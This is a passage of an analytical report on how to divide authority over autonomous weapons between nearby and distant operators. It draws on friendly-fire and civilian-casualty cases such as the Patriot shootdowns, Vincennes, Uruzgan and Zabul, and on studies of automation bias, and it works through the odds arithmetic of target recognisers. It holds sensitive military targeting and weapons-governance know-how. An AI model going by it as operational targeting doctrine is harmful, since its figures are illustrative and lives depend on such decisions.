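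The public summary didn't explain why the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, and the newspaper's account doesn't state how long they had to decide. The military disciplined nobody. The Aviationist's *[Updated] U.S. Super Hornet Shot Down in Friendly Fire Over Red Sea* (2024), looking back on the case, reports that the investigators blamed a series of misjudgments, not negligence.

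The two shootings make it hard to argue that release authority is safer with either a local crew or a distant headquarters. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information about the wider situation. In the Hornet case, a headquarters held authority and had reports from two batteries, but the connection between the batteries made a shared error more convincing.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Fox News, citing the published summary, reported that Patriot did well against Iraqi ballistic missiles and appears to have shot down nine. But a Patriot also wrongly tracked a third friendly fighter, whose pilot bombed a radar in response. According to SpaceNews, the panel thought the systems had too much autonomy and that the troops should have played a larger part in choosing targets. The panel also criticised poor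 combat identification and the inability to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

The criticism of "too much autonomy" makes sense, even though people ordered the launches, if the important decision came earlier, when the computer labelled a jet as a missile. Someone who then has a minute to approve an attack on a "missile" is mostly deciding whether to defend themselves, and the answer is fairly obvious. The weakness did not surprise the experts. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the panel as puzzled that the deficiency "never garners enough resolve and support to result in a robust fix".

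### Vincennes: correct data and a wrong conclusion

In the best-known air defence disaster, the US cruiser Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, close to a commercial air route.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. Members of the crew nevertheless told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. Rogers, who had the authority to fire, had less than four minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat. The crew could read the aircraft's altitude on their displays, and they radioed the aircraft several times but got no answer. Fogarty thought that stress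 might have played a major part in the incident, as might the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

Aegis supplied the aircraft's altitude and transponder code, and people had to work out what they meant. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore oversimplifies a little when it says that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The civilian code didn't prove that the aircraft was an airliner, because a military aircraft can transmit one too, but the airliner's climb should have made the crew doubt that it was attacking.

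Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, attributes the shooting to cognitive overload and suggests that automation that combined the data better might have prevented it. Bode and Watts, who catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and studied several shootings, argue that automation has reduced operators from active controllers to supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". These views are partly compatible, because automation can be used in different ways. Showing the captain that the aircraft was climbing would have helped him, whereas labelling it hostile and asking him to approve a launch would have left him in the same position as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

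Bode and Watts propose three conditions for meaningful control in a specific attack. Operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's conclusion. They should also be able to abort the attack. The crew that fired on the Tornado arguably met none of the three conditions, although a human approved the shot.

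Newer equipment has these problems too. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, another Aegis ship, shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier in the Red Sea. The crew had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group then attacking the carrier's escorts. Both people on board the jet ejected and survived. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch didn't know that their IFF system wasn't working, and the crew ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. A second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet.

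In the Tornado case the aircraft's IFF had failed, and here the ship's had. In both cases, the operators got no reply from a friendly jet and didn't know that a fault was the reason. A missing reply is evidence of an enemy only if the IFF works at both ends, so operators need to see whether their equipment is working as well as its output.

The Navy's investigators were harder on the captain than earlier investigators had been on the Patriot crews. They judged the decision to fire wrong given all the information available to him, and called it neither responsible nor prudent. But they found that he had little situational awareness by then, and that his team couldn't help him regain it. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group and had taken no part in planning that day's air strikes.

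### Why people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias, the excessive trust in machines that the Geneva drafts warned about, may lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to do nothing because it raised no alarm. The Patriot crews' errors resemble this bias. The Vincennes crew's disregard of the Aegis data resembles the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

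In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to such advice by surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a partly hidden picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

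Participants with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. Participants who had got every practice question wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, while those who had got them all right switched 18 per cent of the time.

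Changing a wrong answer on good advice is sensible, so switching isn't the same as automation bias. These figures measure how readily people deferred to a computer, but not how often it misled them.

Kahn and colleagues measured that more directly in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey, using the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the estimates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

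The cadets were better than the civilians at resisting bad AI advice, but no better at accepting good advice. They rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the civilians did so in 45.1 per cent. Some who rejected it may have been confident in their first answer.

The study can't establish that military training halves automation bias, because West Point selects its cadets, the cadets knew more about AI, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also students answering an online survey for a little course credit rather than working under fire. More importantly for air defence, the study measured bias only where participants could see enough to catch the error. Training can make people more willing to check a computer's label, but they still need something to compare it with, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had no picture of the aircraft.

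Mistaken deference to a machine is not always a psychological failing. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organisation's procedures tell operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the people who wrote the procedures are at fault. That describes the Patriot crews fairly well, since they did what the army had taught them to do.

A reliable machine can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has watched its computer correctly identify several real missiles has good reason to believe the next label, so it may scrutinise that label less even when it is false.

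### Governing autonomous weapons by control status

In August 2026, The American Mind, an online magazine of the conservative Claremont Institute, proposed that American commanders set a weapons control status for autonomous weapons too. The permitted status would depend on how hard it is to tell targets from everything else. In a declared war zone in the Taiwan Strait, where warships are large and civilian traffic is minimal, a commander could order weapons tight or even free. In central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets, the weapon would be on hold and a human would have to authorise each engagement.

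The advantages of this proposal are that soldiers already know the terms, a particular commander sets each status and has to answer for it, and human judgement is used where there is time for it. *Synthesized Command & Control* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) similarly argues that by the time someone receives an AI's request to approve a specific strike, it is far too late. The 2003 cases partly support this, since a minute was too short to undo a bad classification.

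But weapons control statuses have a serious weakness, because all three shootings could have happened under the strictest one, weapons hold, whichever status was actually in force. The American Mind defines weapons hold as permitting self-defence and attacks on specific orders. The Tornado's attackers fired in what they took to be self-defence, and the headquarters ordered the attack on the Hornet. Captain Rogers ordered the attack on the airliner because he thought his ship was in danger.

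In the village, self-defence would permit an attack on the mortar even under weapons hold. The stricter rule for cities, that a human must authorise each engagement, would help more. But like the American directive, it doesn't specify which human must decide or what that person must be able to see.

The proposal also relies on commanders judging in advance how hard identification will be, and they can get this wrong. Vincennes was at sea, but under an air route. Around the Patriots in Kuwait and Iraq, the danger was that friendly jets would be mistaken for enemy missiles, and a commander who considered only civilians would have missed it. The American Mind would treat every warship "of a certain signature" as presumptively hostile. The Patriot's computer also worked from a signature, and a British jet returning to land matched it. In the Taiwan Strait, allied warships might look enough like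 enemy ones to cause the same error.

Weapons free is also harder to justify on land, because a farmer's truck doesn't carry the equipment that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves. The order allows an attack on anything not positively identified as friendly, which would include civilians, who are neither friend nor enemy. That reverses the presumption of protection in the Pentagon's manual, so weapons free could be lawful only where other evidence had already ruled out civilians.

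The American Mind answers doubts about trusting commanders by noting that they already set these statuses for human crews. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks commanders are reckless, but a commander who orders weapons tight can rely on a human crew to hesitate, ask a question or notice something odd, whereas with an autonomous weapon the order relies on the target description alone. There is also reason to doubt the promise that the commander "owns the consequences". After both Patriot shootings, investigators knew who had fired and under what authority, but nobody was disciplined, because the people involved had followed procedure or made honest mistakes.

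A commander could make the statuses more useful by tying them to evidence. An order might allow weapons tight only while a named source, such as a working IFF system or an observer with a clear view, can identify the target. The crew would have to switch to weapons hold as soon as that source failed. The order would also have to narrow the self-defence exception, for instance by requiring a second kind of sensor to confirm the threat when time allows. Under such an order, someone on the Gettysburg would have had to check whether the IFF was working before the jets returned to land.

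## Judging what near and distant operators know

Making permission to attack depend on a named source helps only if that source is good enough for the decision. In the village, the battalion can draw on the patrol, the controller's video, the commander's records and the weapon's camera. Someone has to judge how good each source is before giving authority to the person who relies on it.

### What to ask about a source

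A commander should ask what a source can show, how old its information is, how often it is wrong, whether its errors are independent of other sources' errors, and whether the person relying on it could tell that it had failed. The answers depend on the decision as well as the source. A patrol leader can hear enough to nominate a target, for example, but not enough to pick out the right truck.

The age of information is the time between when a person or sensor observed the target and when the weapon strikes. A controller whose video is 10 seconds old may spend 20 seconds talking to the commander, and the weapon may need another 20 to dive. By then the video used for the decision is 50 seconds old. A patrol leader's report also ages while people relay it over the radio.

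A source can miss a military target or mistake a civilian object for one. The commander needs a separate figure for each error, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish between them. If the source misses the mortar truck, the patrol remains under fire, but if it mistakes the farm truck for the mortar truck, a strike may kill the farmer.

Sources are independent if an error in one doesn't make the same error in another more likely. Two drones with the same camera may both mistake an irrigation pipe for a mortar tube, much as two Patriot batteries mistook the same jet for a missile in 2003. The patrol is unlikely to make that mistake by ear, although an echo may mislead it about direction.

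Operators notice some failures much more easily than others. A controller will stop when the screen goes black, but may not if the picture freezes and still looks live. A patrol leader usually knows when smoke blocks the view. Neither can easily tell when they have misread a scene they can see clearly.

### Where the target is, and where it was

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) sorts target location error, the gap between a target's given and true positions, into six categories by horizontal error. The last column below adds the time a vehicle moving at 10 metres a second (36 kilometres an hour) takes to cover that distance.

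| Category | Horizontal error | Time to travel that far at 10 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| I | up to 6 metres | up to 0.6 seconds |
| II | 7 to 15 metres | up to 1.5 seconds |
| III | 16 to 30 metres | up to 3 seconds |
| IV | 31 to 91 metres | up to about 9 seconds |
| V | 92 to 305 metres | up to about 30 seconds |
| VI | over 305 metres | more than about 30 seconds |

These distances are given at 90 percent confidence. If a fix has an error of 6 metres, the truck should be within 6 metres of the coordinates nine times in ten and farther away one time in ten, even when the equipment works properly.

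The category a device can achieve also depends on the target and its surroundings. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a portable imagery tool capable of Category I may not achieve it for a vehicle parked in a field that its stored images show poorly. An aircraft's targeting pod capable of Category II may not achieve that for a trench or a covered bunker, which hardly stands out on the sensor. A commander who has read only the device's specification may therefore expect too much of it.

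Joint doctrine advises against delaying an attack to get more accurate coordinates than the mission requires, and it doesn't generally require anyone to know the error category of the coordinates before approving a mission. That is sensible when a pilot will look for the target before releasing a bomb. If a weapon simply flies to the coordinates, the person approving the attack should ask how large the error is.

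Even an exact position fix goes out of date. A vehicle moving in a straight line at 10 metres a second is 300 metres from where it was 30 seconds ago. If the driver may have turned, the vehicle could be anywhere in a circle of about 28 hectares. The patrol leader's rough report that the truck is passing the well now may then be more useful than exact coordinates from half a minute ago.

When an autonomous weapon arrives, it can search for the mortar truck again, but the wider it has to search, the more vehicles it will come across that it could mistake for the truck.

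### What a recogniser's answer is worth

Suppose the weapon's software flags vehicles that it classifies as military. In tests it flagged 95 percent of military vehicles and, wrongly, 5 percent of civilian ones. The probability that a flagged vehicle is military depends on what share of the vehicles in the area are military, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

In a district with 100 military vehicles and 1,900 civilian ones, software that flags 95 percent of military vehicles and 5 percent of civilian ones would flag 95 of each. A flagged vehicle would then be as likely to be civilian as military. On a stretch of front with 1,900 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, the same software would flag 1,805 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones, so over 99 percent of the flagged vehicles would be military.

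The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (share of military vehicles flagged ÷ share of civilian vehicles flagged)

For this software the ratio is 95 to 5, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19. In the district, the odds that a vehicle is military start at 1 to 19 and become even. At the front, they start at 19 to 1 and become 361 to 1.

Positive identification requires reasonable certainty, which is not defined as a percentage, but a 50 percent chance of being right hardly meets that standard. The same software could be good enough at the front and unacceptable in the village. An approval that specifies the weapon but not the place therefore omits a major factor in whether the weapon will hit the right target.

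The starting odds must come from a source other than the recogniser. The commander's records may show how many vehicles the village has, and a patrol leader who has walked through it may know that half the farmers drive the same truck as the mortar crew. Either source could be out of date by the afternoon. When the market opens and 40 more civilian vehicles arrive, a flagged vehicle is less likely to be the mortar crew's, even though the software hasn't changed.

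### Two sources, or the same source twice

A second source can help a great deal. Suppose the controller also has a radar that recognises military vehicles at the same rates as the camera software, and that its errors are independent of the software's. In the district, the camera software has flagged 95 military and 95 civilian vehicles. The radar would flag about 90 of those military vehicles but only about 5 of the civilian ones. A vehicle flagged by both is 95 percent likely to be military, up from 50 percent when relying on the camera software alone.

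If a colleague watches the same video and agrees with the controller, the probability that the controller is right may not rise, because whatever made the farm truck look like a mortar truck is still in the picture. Even so, both may feel surer, and automation bias can add to their confidence if the software has already drawn a red box around the truck.

Many pairs of sources are only partly independent. If half of the radar's results were copied from the camera and the other half were independent, agreement between them would raise the probability to 65 percent, not 95. A force that counts sources without checking how they are related could therefore be nearly certain of its targets when about one in three was civilian.

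Disagreement between sources matters as much as agreement. If the camera flags a vehicle and the radar doesn't, the two results cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 19. When two equally good sources disagree, the commander knows no more than before either result came in, so it would be a mistake to treat the disagreement as a minor doubt about a confirmed target.

In the village, the patrol is probably the best source to combine with the video, because it hears the mortar and sees the road from another side. The sound matters because a decoy that fools two cameras may still be silent.

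### Recognition outside the test range

The 95 and 5 percent in the example come from a test, and they apply to the village only if conditions there resemble those in the test. Mud, smoke, winter light or an unfamiliar make of truck may change both rates, and an enemy who has learned what the software looks for can change them deliberately. If the software still flags 95 percent of military vehicles in the village but now wrongly flags 15 percent of civilian ones, and 1 vehicle in 20 is military, only a quarter of its flags are correct. The controller's screen may look the same as before. The Patriot computer that mistook the Tornado for a missile failed in much the same way, because its criteria didn't suit the conditions in Iraq.

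Better testing would help, but software that keeps learning is harder to test. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations, expected traditional tests to be unsuited to systems that change over time, because a result describes the system only as it was on the day of the test.

A force could also check a recogniser locally before relying on it, by running it over the village with no weapon attached and having people verify what it flags. If it examined 60 vehicles known to be civilian and flagged none, the force could be about 95 percent confident that the false alarm rate there was below 5 percent. That is a fairly small sample to collect, but the vehicles would have to be typical of the village, and the result would no longer apply if the weather or traffic changed much. Measuring how many military vehicles the software misses would be harder, because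 the force would probably have few known enemy vehicles to test it on.

### Kandahar, 2001: an exact fix on the wrong place

Past strikes show how sources fail. On 5 December 2001, American special forces near Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan, were protecting Hamid Karzai, who became the country's interim leader that day. A member of an air control party used a satellite navigation receiver to work out the position of Taliban fighters across a river. After he changed the receiver's batteries, it displayed its own location instead, and he radioed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber. A 2,000-pound bomb landed among the Americans and their Afghan allies.

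The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* attributed this explanation to unnamed defence officials in March 2002, while the military was still investigating. The bomb killed three American soldiers and an uncertain number of Afghans. The Pentagon first reported six Afghan deaths, but Karzai's brother and local fighters put the number at about 25, and a spokesman for the American command said he had no reason to challenge their estimate. *Air Power Against Terror*, a RAND history of the campaign, gives five.

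The man with the receiver was on the battlefield, and the bomb went to the coordinates he had sent. They may have been accurate to within a few metres, but they were his own hill's coordinates, not the target's, so a more precise receiver would not have helped. A receiver that went blank after a battery change would have been much safer than one that displayed a plausible number, because he would have had to enter the target again.

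He knew his own location, which gave him one independent check. Comparing the target's coordinates with the team's own would have exposed the mistake in seconds. Anyone who activates a weapon from nearby could make the same comparison, and so could a distant controller who has the patrol's position. It would be better if both did it separately.

### Uruzgan, 2010: what the video showed and what the commander heard

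On 21 February 2010, a US special forces team and Afghan troops were preparing to search an area in Uruzgan province when two vehicles were seen driving towards them by a Predator drone crew in Nevada. According to CNA, the crew watched for about three and a half hours while the vehicles changed direction several times and stopped so that the passengers could pray. A third vehicle joined them. By the end, the vehicles were about 12 kilometres from the team.

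Imagery analysts studying the same video at another site told the drone crew that there were children in the vehicles. Their descriptions were generally less aggressive than those the crew passed on. The analysts had no direct link to the team, and its commander never learned that they had reported children. Helicopters attacked the vehicles with missiles and then fired rockets at people. They stopped when the pilots saw bright clothing of the kind Afghan women wear.

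The attack killed up to 23 Afghans and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The investigating general found that the crew had ignored or played down evidence that the convoy was not an attacking force, and he called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). He also faulted command posts in Afghanistan for failing to analyse the situation properly or give the commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. Four officers received reprimands and two received milder admonishments.

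The analysts noticed children in the same video although they, like the crew in Nevada, were far from Uruzgan, so distance does not explain the failure. The information was lost between the analysts and the commander because the crew was the only channel between them. A second viewer of the same feed can therefore add something if they have different training, but only if their disagreement reaches the person who decides. A crew that summarises two opinions as one leaves out that disagreement, which is the most useful thing the analysts had to offer.

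The investigation credited the ground commander with tactical patience for letting the situation develop for hours. Waiting usually helps because observers can learn more about the people and vehicles they are watching, but the extra hours are useful only if someone is looking for evidence that the first impression was wrong. In this case, the commander mostly received more reports from the same crew. American forces in Kabul also watched a car for about eight hours on 29 August 2021, but they still mistook it for an imminent threat and killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

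The helicopter pilots had the closest view and were the ones who recognised the mistake, but only after they had fired. They had arrived believing the vehicles were an immediate threat. If the commander had asked them to look for women and children before firing, they might have seen the clothing in time, but this is far from certain because the people were in moving vehicles.

### Zabul, 2014: a sensor that could not see the markers

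On the evening of 9 June 2014, American and Afghan soldiers were waiting for helicopters in the Gaza Valley, in Zabul province, when one group came under fire. Six of its soldiers climbed a ridge to get out of the low ground. According to USCENTCOM's *Investigation Report of the Fixed Wing Close Air Support Airstrike* (2014), not everyone directing the air support was properly informed of the move. The crew of a B-1B bomber then saw muzzle flashes on the ridge.

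Someone on the ground asked the bomber's crew whether they could see any infrared strobes, the flashing lights that mark friendly troops at night, and the crew said no. The bomber's targeting pod could not detect such strobes, but both the crew and members of the ground team believed it could. The briefing for the attack also placed the nearest friendly troops 300 metres to the west, although their last reported position was about 150 metres south-east of the ridge. The bomber took about 21 minutes and four passes to drop two bombs, which killed all six soldiers on the ridge, five Americans and one Afghan.

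The question about strobes was a good one, and with a different sensor it might have saved the people on the ridge. But this pod would have shown no strobes whether they were friends or enemies, so seeing none should not have changed anyone's estimate of the odds. The missing IFF reply from the Tornado had misled a Patriot crew in the same way.

Smaller gaps made the error harder to catch. The controller had joined the team only two or three days before the operation, the team had not held a full rehearsal, and the pocket maps left out at least one key location because it fell between two pages. None of these would matter much alone, but each removed a chance to notice that the flashes were not where an enemy would be. With 21 minutes available, the most useful check was probably a radio call asking each group where all its people were.

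USCENTCOM concluded that the deaths were avoidable if the team had followed standard procedures and communicated effectively. The US military disagreed about who was to blame. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the Air Force denied that its crew's mistakes had directly caused the deaths, and that the Army's top special operations officer had cleared two of the soldiers cited in the investigation. The Army was also reviewing whether its procedures needed to change, according to the U.S. Army's *Afghanistan Fratricide Investigation report findings released* (2014). Whoever was at fault, someone who understood what the pod could detect would have known to ignore its reading.

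### Controllers who could not see

A controller who cannot see the target often knows the area only through a map of where friendly units are supposed to be. CNA summarises two cases from Iraq in 2003 that show how this can go wrong. In one, on 28 March, two American A-10 pilots near Basra spotted a convoy with something orange on it. They thought it might be a panel that marks friendly vehicles, and asked their controller whether any were nearby. The controller told them they were well clear of friendly forces. The pilots then decided the orange objects were rockets and attacked. The vehicles were British, and the attack killed one soldier and wounded four.

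The pilots had noticed the right clue and asked the right question. They then set aside good local evidence because the controller, who couldn't see the convoy, sounded sure about it. Without the controller's answer, they might have looked again.

Five days earlier, in Nasiriyah, a company of US Marines called for air support during a fierce fight, without knowing that another company had crossed a bridge to the north. The first company told the A-10 pilots that there were no friendly forces beyond the bridge, and the pilots made at least eight attacks there. When the marines under attack tried to retreat over the bridge, the first company told the pilots not to let them cross. According to CNA, American fire killed ten or more marines. The first company did not know where its own side was, even though it was in the battle itself.

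In both cases, "there are no friendly forces there" meant only that the speaker knew of none. A controller could say whether the area is confirmed clear or they just don't know of any friendly forces there, and when each unit last reported its position. The Joint Chiefs of Staff urge controllers to be especially careful when they rely on a scout, an observer or a video link to target something remotely. A commander dividing authority over an autonomous weapon could go further and withhold release authority from any controller who can't account for every friendly group in the search area.

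### Why people at close range also misidentify

Misidentification means attacking civilians or friendly troops in the mistaken belief that they are the enemy. CNA found that it accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan, though people often assume that most civilians die because they are near a correctly identified target. In these cases of misidentification, soldiers linked intelligence to the wrong person, misread someone's behaviour or appearance, or lost track of the situation around them.

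In Kunar province on 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post saw four people digging and moving rocks on the next ridge. Enemy fighters had attacked the post every day for a week, and one of the figures seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. None wore the headscarves that local women traditionally wear. The commander approved an attack in self-defence. The people were girls cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and using their headscarves to carry it. The attack killed one and wounded four, all aged between 6 and 17.

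The soldiers had good reason to expect an attack, but that didn't give them good reason to think that most people on the ridge were attackers. If villagers cut grass there every morning and fighters came for a few minutes a day, most people on the ridge would be villagers even in a week of daily attacks. The soldiers had a direct view and no delay, but they didn't know how likely a person on the ridge was to be an attacker to begin with.

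In another case, from February 2010, a sniper shot a man who had climbed out of a ditch shortly after a firefight, carrying what looked like a weapon. Afghan police with the sniper team then realised that he was a local farmer. Their knowledge could have saved him, but nobody asked them in time. A patrol leader with authority over an autonomous weapon could be in the same position if the only person who knows the village isn't watching the screen.

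From 2009, planners in the international force in Afghanistan began placing snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery and bombs, and using surveillance to learn an area's "pattern of life", or what was normal there. Soldiers then had fewer judgements to make under pressure. CNA reports that civilian casualties from the force's operations fell, with no apparent harm to its missions or its own safety. The force also improved its guidance and training over the same period, so it is unclear how much the study of normal life contributed. But knowledge of normal life is the kind of information that was missing in Kunar, and a distant headquarters has the time and archives to provide it when a patrol can't gather it for itself.

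CNA concludes that a human decision at the moment of firing doesn't always prevent mistakes, and that people should exercise control throughout the planning of an attack. The cases support this, but a final check before firing is still useful when the person making it can see something the others can't and feels free to act on it. The pilots in Uruzgan stopped the attack when they saw the clothing, and the pilots near Basra were right to wonder about the orange panels.

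### Why the cases give no error rate

These strikes are known because they went wrong. Investigators rarely write reports when a patrol leader or a drone crew identifies a target correctly or holds fire for good reason. The cases therefore can't show whether near or distant operators make more mistakes.

Suppose near operators made 20 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and distant operators made 10 in 1,000. A list of those mistakes would include twice as many by near operators, although distant operators erred five times as often per decision. CNA's figure of about half is similarly limited because it is a share of casualties. It doesn't mean that half of all identifications or strikes were wrong.

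The list is probably incomplete as well. A force soon notices when it has killed its own soldiers, and in Kunar the district police reported the dead and wounded girls within an hour. If a strike kills civilians far from any patrol, the force may keep counting them as fighters, so the record may make distant operators look better than they are.

CNA recommends comparing how often autonomous and other weapons hit people by mistake. A force could compare near and distant operators in the same way if it recorded every identification, including those that led to no attack, along with the sources used and their age. It would then have to investigate a random sample, whether or not anyone had complained. It should compare identifications made under similar conditions, because near operators often decide under fire while distant ones may have hours. Otherwise a battalion might conclude that its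 patrol leaders are bad at identifying targets, when they had been working under harder conditions.

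## Dividing authority over an autonomous weapon step by step

Once the battalion knows how good its sources are, it can write an order that sets out what the patrol leader, the controller and the commander may each decide. Because there is no published scheme, the procedure below adapts practices from close air support and air defence, and from two proposals for autonomous weapons. Its numbers and allocations are examples rather than doctrine.

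### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux would base American policy on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. For certification, he wants one organisation, such as the US Army's Fires Center of Excellence, to oversee doctrine and training for autonomous weapons. Operators would earn a formal qualification through classroom work and graded simulated missions. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Terminal Attack Controller (JTAC) Training Program* (2023) already sets minimum standards of this kind for controllers. A separate qualification for the weapon would help in the village because the patrol leader could earn it without training as a controller.

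His claim about authority is more contentious. He argues that if a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful attack, that planning satisfies the human judgement required to launch the weapon. He builds on Work, who thinks it is enough that the weapon's choice of target follows from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. There is a good case for this, because a staff has time, maps and a lawyer, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and a screen that mislabelled the aircraft. Work adds that approving every step can be impossible. One American bomb releases 40 small submunitions that find their own targets within seconds, so supervising them would take 40 operators.

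But planning can't settle facts that change afterwards, such as the arrival of the family with the handcart. Deveraux's claim is about the launch, so it allows supervision afterwards, but he doesn't generally require any. Work also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon to have sufficient information about the target and its surroundings, including whether civilians are present. Training alone can't provide that information, and a certified staff with an hour-old picture of the village might not have it.

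Deveraux's warning against holding release authority too high is easier to accept. The convoy strike that Brady described in *Putting the Enemy Back in CAS* shows how distant approval can cause delay without adding knowledge. But if the commander passes the whole decision down, the patrol leader must also judge the civilian harm, without a lawyer or the map that marks the school. The commander can avoid this by delegating activation and keeping the decision about how much harm to accept.

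Deveraux prefers to forbid a few specific things and leave the rest to commanders, who would work through his planning checklist. They would set the weapon's bounds, refine the permitted targets for each phase of the operation, and state why the mission needs an autonomous weapon, for example because communications are poor. A ban on attacking wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones, for example, would rule out an autonomous search for the mortar truck, so a person would have to pick it out.

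Some of Deveraux's examples show why such prohibitions matter. In one, loitering weapons watch a supply route that the enemy must use, and may attack any group of three or more vehicles. The convoy in Uruzgan had three vehicles and carried more than 30 civilians. Even if the enemy has to use a road, other people may use it too. However, Deveraux assumes that the first such weapons will stay far from civilians, so the village is a harder case than most he had in mind.

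He also suggests that commanders need less certainty about a target when the enemy is about to overrun a position. The law does require less checking when there is less time. But soldiers often misjudge emergencies, as they did in Kunar, so an order that relaxes the standard whenever troops feel threatened would relax it when mistakes are most likely.

### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders record their decisions beforehand in an "advance control directive". It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. The military directive would govern a weapon when nobody can intervene.

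To prepare a directive, a commander would work through scenarios in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people could follow the machine's decisions. The directive would describe the weapon and the conditions in which it works, the missions the commander authorises, the legal rules, and the risks the commander will accept. It would also state who is responsible for what, how to handle safety and damaged equipment, and what the weapon must record.

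A directive has advantages over a general assurance that a staff has planned well. Investigators can read it afterwards, and a subordinate can read it beforehand and object. The commander also signs it without time pressure, so it is hard to blame a bad limit on the confusion of battle.

Devitt acknowledges the medical model's weaknesses, citing extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that patients and doctors discussed. Wars are at least as hard to predict. She replies that people can restrict a machine to a few functions that they can plan for, and that it won't depart from what they authorised. This makes the weapon more predictable, but it also means that it will carry out a plan even when the plan no longer makes sense.

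The medical model also has a safeguard, because a patient's directive guides a relative or doctor who can see the patient and interpret the document. This can easily be lost when the model is applied to weapons, since a weapon out of contact has nobody in that role. Devitt's directive can give duties to subordinates near the weapon, including watching what it does and intervening, but only as an additional item. In a village, assigning these duties should be compulsory wherever someone is close enough to carry them out.

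The directive also differs from a patient's consent because patients accept risks to themselves, whereas a commander accepts them on behalf of people in the village who have agreed to nothing. Devitt answers that commanders themselves risk legal blame and moral injury, which may make them careful. But the villagers still have no say, so the directive lacks the moral force of a patient's consent and is better understood as an order with unusually good records.

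The battalion could prepare, weeks in advance, a directive for attacks on mortars in villages, leaving blanks for the facts that only the patrol can supply on the day.

### Fix the limits

The commander should set the weapon's limits before deciding who activates it, because they determine how much that person has to know.

The first step is to define the target class. "A truck with a mortar on it" is safer than "a military truck", but the weapon may miss a mortar under a tarpaulin. The narrower class may therefore mean a longer wait for the patrol, which the commander has to weigh against the greater danger to farmers from the broader class.

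A large search area helps when nobody knows where the target is, but it increases the risk of a mistake. According to Work, the United States developed and successfully tested a loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) for missile launchers. It never fielded the weapon because leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially as the search area or duration grew.

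Even in a small area, a longer search raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose four civilian vehicles are near the yard and another arrives every five minutes. A five-minute search could encounter five of them, and an hour's search 16. If the software wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian vehicles, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from about 23 percent to about 56 percent, unless the weapon finds the mortar first. Short permissions take up the commander's time because someone has to renew them, but each renewal is also a chance to look again.

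The weapon should normally be allowed only one engagement when civilians are near. Allowing several makes sense against a mortar battery if the remaining mortars would drive off after the first strike. Otherwise, the first strike is a good moment to stop, because people may run towards the explosion to help.

Commanders already mark such limits on maps. American forces, for example, use no-fire areas, where they may not fire without special approval. As an exception, a unit attacked from inside the area may respond with the minimum force needed to defend itself. The battalion should decide in advance whether this exception covers the autonomous weapon or only the patrol's own rifles and machine guns. It should probably not cover a weapon searching among houses.

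### List who can see what

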